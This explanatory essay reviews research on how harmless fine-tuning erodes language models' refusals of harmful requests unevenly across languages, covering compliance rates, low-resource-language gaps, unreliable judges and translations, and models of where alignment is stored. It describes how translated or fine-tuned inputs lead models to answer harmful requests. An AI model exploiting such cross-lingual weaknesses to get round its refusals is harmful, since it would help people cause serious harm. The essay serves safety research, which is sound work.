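# What uneven loss of safe behavior across languages shows about where a language model's values are stored

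## How language models are aligned and how they handle many languages

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Before releasing such a model as an assistant, developers align it, which means training it to behave in particular ways, above all to be helpful and to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can weaken these refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In a model that handles many languages, the loss is often larger in some languages than in others. This unevenness can help show whether the model has one set of values shared by all languages, one set that it accesses poorly in some languages, or partly separate sets for different languages.

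Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) show in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer more harmful requests in one language and fewer in another. They had a language model write 1,000 everyday instructions with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated the set into eight languages. They then fine-tuned small open models on one language version at a time. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data. After training on the Hindi version, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B answered 50.5% of the harmful requests in English, up from 34.5%, but 13.7% in Hindi, down from 23.0%. Google's Gemma-3-4B showed roughly the opposite pattern. After Portuguese training, it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese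 as before, while fine-tuning in languages other than English generally lowered the share it answered in English.

A model's compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers, which some studies call the violation rate or attack success rate. Erosion is the loss of safe behavior after fine-tuning, whether or not the fine-tuning data were harmful. In the Llama case, the fall in Hindi compliance is less certain than the rise in English, because in a gentler run of the same fine-tuning, compliance rose slightly in Hindi, to 25.3%, and rose to 43.0% in English. In both runs, safe behavior eroded far more in English than in Hindi, even though the training text was in Hindi.

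### How developers align a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets slightly better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The mix of languages is usually lopsided. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7% of the two trillion training tokens for Llama-2, an open model family used in much of the early research. German made up only 0.17%, but that is still 3.4 billion tokens, which helps explain how a mostly English model can handle German at all.

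A pretrained model continues text and has no settled habit of refusing anything. Developers usually build that habit in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to predict good answers to example requests, including polite refusals of harmful ones. Then they train on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from its behavior at the start of this stage.

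Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains on the comparisons themselves. It minimizes the average of a loss that Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* For one request $x$ with a preferred answer $y^{+}$ and a rejected answer $y^{-}$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^{+}) - g(y^{-})\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

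Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. In safety training, the preferred answer is typically a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. The loss falls as training makes the refusal more likely, relative to the harmful reply, than it is under the frozen copy.

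The formula treats requests and answers as strings of tokens, regardless of language. If every pair is in English, the procedure directly rewards only English refusals, and any effect on refusals in Hindi depends on how the model generalizes. Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to other languages only partly. *MPO* (2025) reports a test of three models on translations of 100 preference pairs from a widely used English safety dataset. The models' preference for the safe answer over the unsafe one was significantly weaker in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

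Developers could run DPO in any language for which they have preference pairs, but for most languages they don't have them. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets published between 2018 and 2024, found a "clear lack of non-English datasets", and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 113 out of 144, or 78.5%, that were exclusively in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing language gap. The lack of non-English data also affects actual models. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the technical report for an open model with 65 billion parameters, describes one public dataset after another in its safety fine-tuning as English.

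Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, give four reasons for the shortage. Recruiting native speakers for such unpleasant work is slow and expensive. Human experts who probe models for weaknesses rarely cover low-resource languages at scale. Machine translation of English requests doesn't add local context, such as a country's own extremist movements. And language models, which could otherwise produce the data cheaply, often refuse to write or translate harmful requests. Hawkins and colleagues met the same refusals, so they used Google Translate for their test questions and had native speakers correct the output.

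### Three senses of "where"

Asking where a model stores its values requires some idea of what there is inside a model to store them in. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Llama-2 comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion of them. The parameters sit in a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest version and 80 in the largest, and a text passes through the layers in order. For every token the model holds a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest version. Each layer computes an update from the lists for that token and all earlier tokens, and adds it on:

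$$a_{\ell}(t) = a_{\ell-1}(t) + U_{\ell}\big(a_{\ell-1}(1), \dots, a_{\ell-1}(t)\big)$$

In this formula, $a_{\ell}(t)$ is the list for token number $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $U_{\ell}$ is the update that the parameters of layer $\ell$ define. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. A Hindi sentence and its English translation pass through the same parameters but produce different activations, at least at first.

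"Where" a model's values are stored can mean three things. First, it can mean which weights a behavior depends on. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which removes part of the model to see what changes. For example, Zhang and colleagues switched off the neurons (small computing units within a layer) that were most active for a given language, and accuracy on math problems dropped mainly in that language. Second, it can mean which pattern of activations carries the relevant information while the model processes a request. Work on the refusal direction, a single direction among the activations whose removal suppresses refusal, uses this sense. Researchers can test it by patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Third, it can mean the languages and situations in which the model refuses, which is all that compliance rates measure.

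In the experiment with harmless data, the size of the change in a model's activations often didn't match the size of the change in its behavior. Hawkins and colleagues averaged each model's activations on 44 harmful prompts, subtracted the average for 44 harmless ones, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the difference. English fine-tuning moved it furthest in five of six models, yet the models fine-tuned in English often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. The size of a shift in activations is therefore a poor guide to the size of the shift in behavior. Behavior is also a poor guide to weights, because fine-tuning in Hindi alters parameters that the model also uses to process English. Refusals can therefore change unevenly across languages even if Hindi and English don't have separate parameters.

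### What the languages share

Most research on how language models handle multiple languages is about ordinary meaning, not safety. It fairly consistently supports the view that early layers process the specific language of the input, middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, and late layers turn the result into words of a particular language.

Much of this picture comes from a 2024 study in which Wendler and colleagues examined Llama-2 with the logit lens. This technique takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a next-token prediction and applies it to earlier layers. The researchers gave the model prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. Through the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle,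 the probability of the English "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it later and spiked in the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues favored the interpretation that the middle layers work in a "concept space" closer to English than to other languages, though the results could also mean that the model translates everything into English first.

If that is right, the tilt toward English should depend on the training data, and it does. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared several models and found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese text, were closer to Chinese even when the model was processing English. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, yet English sentences and their Chinese translations still produced similar activations there. Harrasse,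 Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models, including one that learned from French, German, Arabic and Chinese in equal parts and from no English. Using a tool that breaks activations into separate components, they measured how evenly each component responded across languages. Sharing was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again toward the end, whether English made up 90% of the data, 20% or none. Models therefore form a shared space even without a dominant language, though a dominant language tilts that space toward itself.

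Intervention experiments suggest that models use the similar activations they form across languages, rather than merely producing them as a byproduct. Wu and colleagues altered activations in the shared space using English and got predictable changes in output in other languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same components for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the components for "opposite" with ones for "synonym" that they had found using an English prompt, the model produced synonyms in the other languages too.

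Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, applied patching to mistakes. They collected multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, then copied middle-layer activations from the English run into the failing one. This often corrected the answer. Activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter worked less well, so the patch carried more information than the letter. In such cases the model had the ability to answer but failed to use it in the other language. This is an example of a shared store that the model accesses poorly in one language, though refusals may not work the same way.

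How much languages share inside a model varies between models, and sharing is least complete for the languages with the least data. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its components between languages that a smaller model does. Harrasse and colleagues found no rise in sharing toward the middle of the four-layer models they trained. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 by using the activations for a sentence in one language to pick out its translation from nearly a thousand candidates in another. The middle layers did best, but average accuracy over 35 languages stayed below 50%, and accuracy for low-resource languages was less than half that average. Zhang and colleagues found some neurons that respond to one language, some that respond to all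 ten they tested, and others that respond to several but not all.

Even models trained separately on different languages appear to share some internal structure. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had each learned from a single language and had no parameters in common. Using a few thousand translated sentence pairs, they computed a rotation that lines up one model's activations with another's without stretching them. They then gave the German model a prompt asking for a country's capital, and at the country's name replaced its activations with rotated ones from the English model, which was processing the name of a different country. In 85% of 870 cases, this made the other country's capital more likely. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as flipping the prediction, but the figure includes cases where the other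 capital didn't become the top answer. Because any increase counts, chance is about 50%. Patching in the German model's own activations gave a ceiling of 98%. Across five target languages, the rate ranged from 66% to 85%. The experiment covered only simple facts in small models, but the results suggest that a good part of the common structure comes from what languages describe rather than from training on them together.

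Two models can represent meaning in similar ways without sharing values. Suppose a developer trained the English model to refuse harmful requests. The German and English models might still represent the meaning of those requests in closely matching ways, but the German model would refuse nothing new, because the training never changed its parameters. Some transfer is much more likely within a single multilingual model, because its languages share parameters. But recognizing what a request means and declining to answer it are different steps. Safety training in English could attach refusal to the shared meaning, to cues that only English text provides, or to some mixture of the two.

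Fine-tuning may also affect the two steps differently. When Liu and Niehues fine-tuned their models to pick out details such as dates and places from spoken-style commands, the models' ability to match translations barely changed, going from 39.1% to 39.4% in Llama 3 and from 21.4% to 20.9% in Qwen 2.5. They did not test refusals, while Hawkins and colleagues tested refusals but not translation matching. If translation matching stayed as steady in the models that lost refusals unevenly, fine-tuning must have damaged something other than shared meaning.

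Safety also differs across languages before anyone fine-tunes the released model. Neuwinger and colleagues tested released models on 200 harmful requests in English and on translated variants across 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the English requests but 13.7% of the translated variants, while Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0% of the English requests and only 5.3% of the translated variants. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B answered less than 1% of each.

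## How unevenly safe behavior erodes, and how well that is measured

Few studies have measured how harmless fine-tuning changes safe behavior in different languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 papers and concluded that researchers had reported this kind of loss but seldom evaluated it. The most detailed numbers come from Hawkins and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the Hindi and Portuguese examples above. Some of the differences they found between languages may come from how they tested the models. In such experiments, the training language is the language of the fine-tuning data, and the test language is the language of the harmful requests researchers then put to the model.

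### Harmless data in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models of two sizes from each of three families: Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). The nine training languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Danish, Greek, Tagalog and Irish. They repeated each run with three random seeds and at two lengths of training, which gave 324 fine-tuned models. The six original models and 27 from a gentler version of the fine-tuning brought the total to 357. For tests outside English, a program translated each answer into English, and a small judge model decided whether the answer complied with the request.

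The table gives compliance rates, in percent, for the three smallest models and the three training languages that the researchers ran at both strengths.

| Model | Training language | English test: before | gentler run | main run | Test in training language: before | gentler run | main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
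| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

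Gemma-3-1B lost the most safe behavior. Its compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in both kinds of test after training in each language except Irish, and often doubled. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell after training in each language except Chinese, but it had little safe behavior to lose, since it answered 83.2% of the harmful English requests before training. Llama-3.2-1B complied more in English after training in each language, but results in the training languages themselves were mixed.

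The larger models changed less than the smaller models in their families, and in a different pattern. English training barely affected Gemma-3-4B, but training in several other languages sharply raised its compliance in the training language, with the largest rise, fourfold, in Portuguese. Llama-3.2-3B complied more in English after every kind of training, but its compliance in the training language rose only when that language was Hindi, English, Portuguese or Spanish. In a smaller check on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only English and Hindi, a Llama model again complied more in English after fine-tuning, while two Qwen models complied less. English training raised this Llama model's English compliance more than Hindi training did, the reverse of the result for Llama-3.2-1B.

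How uneven these losses look depends on whether they are measured as ratios or in percentage points. Hawkins and colleagues mostly use ratios, dividing the compliance rate after fine-tuning by the rate before. By that measure, in two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more when a model was trained and tested in another language than when it was trained and tested in English. But a ratio exaggerates changes from a low starting point, and models usually started lower outside English. After Portuguese training, Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose by 42 or 43 percentage points in both Portuguese and English, but the ratio was 3.4 in Portuguese and 2.4 in English. After Hindi training, compliance rose by 47 points in English and 25 in Hindi, but the ratio was 2.5 in both.

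Which language loses more safe behavior also depends on the strength of the fine-tuning. In the gentler run, the Hindi-trained Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose 27 points in Hindi and 15 in English, but in the main run it rose more in English. If the training settings can reverse the order of two languages, a single experiment can't establish that a model's safety is more fragile in one of them.

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether the losses were related to the amount of text available in each language. They used an existing scale that grades languages from 0 to 5 by the data available online. English, Chinese and Spanish score 5, and Irish, the lowest of the nine, scores 2. They then computed rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For tests in the training language, the correlation between resource level and the compliance ratio was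 0.84 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.70 in Gemma-3-1B, so compliance rose more in languages with more data. The other four models had weaker positive correlations, from 0.23 to 0.62, none of them statistically significant. Within each model family, the larger model had the weaker correlation. For tests in English, no correlation was significant.

I wouldn't put much weight on the two significant results. Each is based on nine languages, and a false positive is quite likely among twelve tests. Irish is also a problem because it has both the lowest resource level and by far the worst training data. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated dataset and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with 1% or 2% in every other language.

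To check whether fine-tuning had also changed the models' general capability, Hawkins and colleagues gave every model a shortened version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English. Scores and English compliance rose together in Gemma-3-1B and, more weakly, in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose as scores fell, and in the other three models compliance generally fell while scores held steady or improved. Gemma-3-1B also answered about as many harmless requests as before, so its extra compliance was specific to harmful ones. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer requests of both kinds, which suggests the model was breaking down rather than becoming safer. When the researchers trained for much longer, compliance often fell to zero, which they also attribute to collapse.

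The same study compared these changes in compliance with the activation shifts described earlier. English training usually produced the largest shifts but often changed compliance least, though it still more than doubled Gemma-3-1B's English compliance. The comparison used the layer 80% of the way through each model and reduced the shifts to the two dimensions along which the fine-tuned models varied most. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts went with more refusals and larger ones with a return toward the original rate. In both Llama models, small shifts went with the largest rises in compliance. The other two models showed no consistent pattern.

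Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift leaves a model uncertain, and that some model families then default to refusing and others to complying. This explanation fits the four models that showed a pattern, but it only describes nine points per model, and nobody has tested it by intervening on the activations. The analysis also used only English prompts, so it can't show what fine-tuning did to the activations for a harmful request in Portuguese, where Gemma-3-4B changed most.

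### Models taught a new language

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) studied a more extreme case by fine-tuning a Llama-3 model on harmless instructions in languages it could not previously write: Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text, and two artificial languages. They then asked 100 harmful questions in English and in the new language. The model trained on Newari gave 32 unsafe answers in English and 44 in Newari. The gap was wider for the artificial languages, with 28 unsafe answers in English and 65 in the new language for one, and 32 and 59 for the other. Two further variants gave 42 and 44 unsafe answers in English, and 67 and 49 in the new language. A GPT-4o model, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, gave 7 in English and 31 in the new language.

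These numbers don't measure erosion directly. Upadhayay and Behzadan report no results for the Llama model before fine-tuning, so we don't know what share of its unsafe English answers fine-tuning caused. The model learned the new languages, including Hindi, after its safety training, so it had no refusals in them to lose. The gap shows that its refusals carried over incompletely to those languages.

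A gap of this kind can even appear without fine-tuning. The same researchers taught Claude 3.5 Sonnet a new language purely through examples in the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. It gave 57 unsafe answers out of 100 in that language and, according to the paper's text, none in English. (The corresponding table lists the English answers as unsafe, apparently by mistake.)

Upadhayay and Behzadan applied the logit lens to the fine-tuned models' answers to 51 harmful questions in the new languages. From about the 25th of 32 layers, English tokens had a higher probability during safe answers than during unsafe ones. They conclude that the safety mechanism is centered on English. The evidence is only a correlation, and it doesn't hold across models. Two variants gave English a higher probability overall but produced more unsafe answers than their counterparts (47 versus 36 for one,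 and 16 versus 14 for the other).

The second test also reversed an earlier ranking. The Newari model gave unsafe answers to 71% of the 51 questions, and one of the artificial-language models to 27%. In the first test, the same two models had given unsafe answers 44% and 65% of the time. The questions were different, and the judge in the second test saw only the first 100 tokens of each answer. Either change could have produced the reversal, so fine comparisons between these models are unreliable.

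### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

Most studies label each answer as either harmful or not harmful. They usually count nonsense and replies in the wrong language as not harmful, which raises the model's safety score.

Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* shows that scoring answers only as safe or unsafe can overstate how often a model refuses harmful requests. A volunteer team tested Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian in one sentence, as many bilingual people do. When the team read the answers, they found many that were neither refusals nor clear compliance. In these, the model switched to an unintended language, treated the request as a translation exercise or wrote something incoherent. The team labelled such answers "confused", and they made up about 30% of the total before any fine-tuning. A two-way test would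 have reported the model as 96% safe, but it refused only 66% of the requests.

After fine-tuning on harmful data in English, about 44% to 45% of the model's answers were confused. A test that only sorts answers into safe and unsafe could therefore understate how many refusals the model had lost, because some had turned into confused answers, which the team doesn't count as unsafe. Nobody knows how a more fluent version of the model would have answered. Cohere Labs also reports that the model's vulnerability looked completely different under different training settings, much as it did for Gemma-3-1B.

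A study of Hausa, a West African language, found an even larger discrepancy. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful Hausa requests to Qwen2.5-7B before any further training. The measured refusal rate was 100%, but the judge rated 96.2% of these supposed refusals as low in quality and only 0.4% as high. For example, when asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, the model described the shop. It did little better on harmless requests, scoring 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness.

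The researchers then trained the model on Hausa safety data in four ways, and the refusal rate stayed at 100% each time. Supervised fine-tuning improved the writing, raising the share of medium- or high-quality answers to 32% or 45%, depending on the dataset. Adding DPO brought the share of low-quality answers back to 94% or 95%. The refusal rate did not reflect these changes because the judge marked any harmless answer as safe. The quality ratings are also limited because they came from a single AI judge rather than native speakers.

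Counting refusals separately from failed answers can change the explanation of a language gap. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports on four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that worked with retrieved pages. The rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the whole drop in harm could come from failed answers rather than greater safety. In larger models of 27 to 31 billion parameters and in closed commercial models, by contrast, refusal was the most common outcome in every language.

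Some newer tests distinguish refusals from failed answers. The scoring rules in *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset for ten African languages, have a separate category for answers that avoid harm only because they are incoherent or off topic. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) judges separately whether each answer declines and whether it gives usable harmful content, so answers that do neither can be told apart from refusals.

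### Faulty translations and unreliable judges

Flawed test prompts can also cause measurement errors. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers check 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests in ten languages. The speakers found notable problems in 11% of them. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car up. An AI judge also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as mostly or entirely benign, including one about preventing credit card fraud.

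Native speakers had corrected the test questions that Hawkins and colleagues used, but the translations of the answers back into English varied in quality. In samples of 100 answers per language, the translation kept the meaning 91% to 99% of the time for six languages, but only 74% of the time for Irish and Tagalog. The researchers argue that a rough translation is usually enough to tell whether a model complied, which is plausible for detailed answers but less so for garbled ones.

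Simple methods of detecting refusals can undercount or overcount them. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a Kazakh test, reports that GPT-4o refused 28.2% of its prompts, but the method searches for set phrases and may mistake an indirect or idiomatic Kazakh refusal for compliance. *LSR* (2026), a test for West African languages, searches for English phrases such as "I can't", which can miss a refusal written in Yoruba. It also flags any answer under 20 words as a likely refusal, so it can count a short, broken answer as one.

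Most recent studies use a language model as the judge instead. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers several studies in which such judges agreed poorly with people in Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi or Odia, and others in which no one checked the judge against people. Those studies involve many kinds of judging, though, and deciding whether an answer is harmful may be easier than grading its quality.

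Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against two human evaluators on 30 answers per language. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Swahili and Korean, and about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. With so few answers, one or two disagreements can change the figure a lot, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for most languages. Still, agreement does not seem to simply decline from high-resource to low-resource languages. The measured compliance rate also depended on the judge, rising from 6.6% to 9.7% for one GPT-4o-mini configuration when Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2.

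Comparing a model with itself before and after fine-tuning removes some of these errors. A mistranslated request is equally wrong both times, and a judge's constant bias in one language affects both scores about equally. Changes in fluency don't cancel out, because training on Portuguese text can change how well a model writes Portuguese. If Gemma-3-1B often produced unusable Portuguese at first, part of its rise from 17.7% to 60.3% may reflect better writing, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. The fall to 4.8% in the Hindi-trained Qwen3-0.6B may reflect worse writing.

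Tests in English avoid most of these difficulties, since they need no translation and the models write English well. They still show large differences between training languages. Llama-3.2-1B's compliance in English was 38.4% after English training and 50.5% after Hindi training on the same material. The evidence that the training language matters is therefore fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence that safety erodes by different amounts in different test languages, because measuring that requires comparing answers of different quality.

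### Separating safety from language difficulty

Zhang, Patel and colleagues try to separate these influences using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are language models, and a correct answer is a safe one. The data are 1.9 million answers to the 315 MultiJail prompts, each asked ten times in each of ten languages. The answers come from 61 configurations of 16 commercial models, with each model tested at up to four levels of randomness, so the configurations aren't independent.

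The method estimates the probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$:

$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

In the first bracket, $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe the model is in language $L$ than in English. The second bracket describes the difficulty of responding safely: $\beta_i$ for the prompt itself, $\gamma_L$ for the language as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ for any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ again turns the result into a value between 0 and 1.

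A model of average robustness ($\theta = 0.92$) has a 92% predicted chance of responding safely in English to a prompt with $\beta = 0$ and the average $\alpha$ of 2.72. The researchers set all the language terms to zero for English. If the same prompt has an extra difficulty $\tau$ of 0.46, the median size, in another language and nothing else changes, the chance drops to 78%.

The data alone can't determine all these terms, because a general difficulty of Swahili would look the same as an extra difficulty in every Swahili prompt. The researchers therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. For the rest, they assumed that most values of $\tau$ are small unless the data clearly showed otherwise. The results depend somewhat on such choices. When they replaced English with another reference language, two lists of the 100 largest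 gaps shared about 55 entries on average.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, although models are usually expected to be least safe in low-resource languages. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude. Changing the reference language left the count between 19 and 22. In a second dataset, XSafety, the count was 22 of 53, but eight Grok configurations had left the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The reversal is therefore common, but which models have it depends partly on the test.

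Garbled answers don't explain the Grok result. The researchers had another model check for signs that Grok had failed to understand the language, and it found them in 2.2% of answers. Without those answers, the compliance rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. Confusion thus seems to be only a minor problem for measuring this family of large models, though it is a serious one for small models. However, the audit defined confusion narrowly, counting any answer that engaged with the content as genuine.

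Two kinds of unevenness remain after adjusting for general language difficulty. The first is in $\delta_{jL}$, the difference between a model's robustness in one language and in English. GPT and Claude models were mostly safer in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were mostly safer in other languages. These differences were stable when the researchers changed a model's randomness settings. Every model received the same translations, so bad translations can't easily explain why different model families show opposite patterns.

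The second kind, measured by $\tau_{iL}$, is specific to particular combinations of prompt and language. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the set of 40 were harder than in English even after the adjustment. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation, so most of it was specific to individual prompts.

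Translation quality explained even less, about 1%, although bad translations caused some of the most extreme cases. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

Much of a model's behavior in one language could still be predicted from the others. When the researchers left out all data for one language and predicted its results from the other nine, they gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Chance would be 50%, and predicting from each model's overall safety rate gave 70.1%. None of the simpler methods used each prompt's average in the other languages, which would have made the comparison fairer.

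Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested only released models, so their results describe unevenness before users fine-tune them. The same equation could be used to measure uneven erosion as a change in $\delta_{jL}$, with the prompt and language terms held constant. That would require repeated answers from each model before and after fine-tuning, and a separate label for answers that don't make sense. Hawkins and colleagues have released their training data and translated test questions, so such a study would be possible for the languages they covered.

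## What an uneven loss can and cannot show about storage

Even a perfect measurement of uneven loss would not show where a model stores its values. Fine-tuning can remove far more refusals in Hindi than in English even when it does equal damage to a single store that both languages use. Losses can also be equal when the stores are separate. If the same training increased refusals in one language and reduced them in the other, that would be better evidence of separate stores, though still not conclusive.

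The shared view is that all languages use one store of alignment. The access view is that some languages reach this store only weakly. The language-bound view is that the model stores part of its alignment separately for particular languages.

### Equal damage, unequal losses

Imagine a model that gives each request a harmfulness score, meaning how far the request's activations lie along the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model tends to refuse when the score is above a certain level, and a request's margin is its distance above that level. Researchers have measured such scores in real models, but the numbers in this example are invented. Let the probability of refusal be the logistic function of the margin $m$:

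$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = h_L - t$$

Here $h_L$ is the score of a typical harmful request in language $L$, and $t$ is the refusal level, which is the same for all languages. Requests in language A have a margin of 4, and requests in language B, which had less training text, have a margin of 1.5. Fine-tuning raises $t$ by 2, so both languages lose the same amount of margin. A second round raises $t$ by 2 again.

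| | Margin in A | Refusals in A | Margin in B | Refusals in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 98% | 1.5 | 82% |
| After a shared loss of 2 | 2 | 88% | −0.5 | 38% |
| After a further loss of 2 | 0 | 50% | −2.5 | 8% |

The first round of damage reduces safe behavior by 10 percentage points in language A and 44 in language B. B loses more because it started closer to the steep part of the curve, not because it has a weaker store of its own. The second round does the same damage, but A loses 38 points and B loses 30, so A now looks like the more fragile language.

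Comparing ratios gives yet another result. In the first round, compliance rises from 1.8% to 11.9% in A, more than sixfold, and from 18% to 62% in B, about 3.4 times. The correct measure in this example is the logarithm of the odds of refusal, which equals the margin and falls by 2 in both languages.

The same conversion to log-odds changes the comparison between languages for Gemma-3-1B, using the compliance rates that Hawkins and colleagues report for their main run. After Portuguese training, the log-odds of compliance rose by about 1.8 in English and 2.0 in Portuguese, a nearly equal loss. After Hindi training, they rose by 2.0 in English and only 1.3 in Hindi. These figures are rough because a compliance rate averages over hundreds of requests with different margins. Even a real difference in lost margin wouldn't prove separate storage, since one language's margin may depend more strongly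 on the shared store than another's.

Simulations show the same effect in actual networks. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria trained a small network with one layer of 100 hidden units to map input patterns to output patterns. Some patterns followed a rule and others didn't, and some appeared 20 times as often as others. Frequent and rule-following patterns ended up furthest from the threshold for a correct answer. When Bullinaria progressively removed connections at random, the patterns nearest the threshold failed first, even though all the patterns used the same hidden units and none was stored separately. A language with little training text might lose its refusals first for a similar reason.

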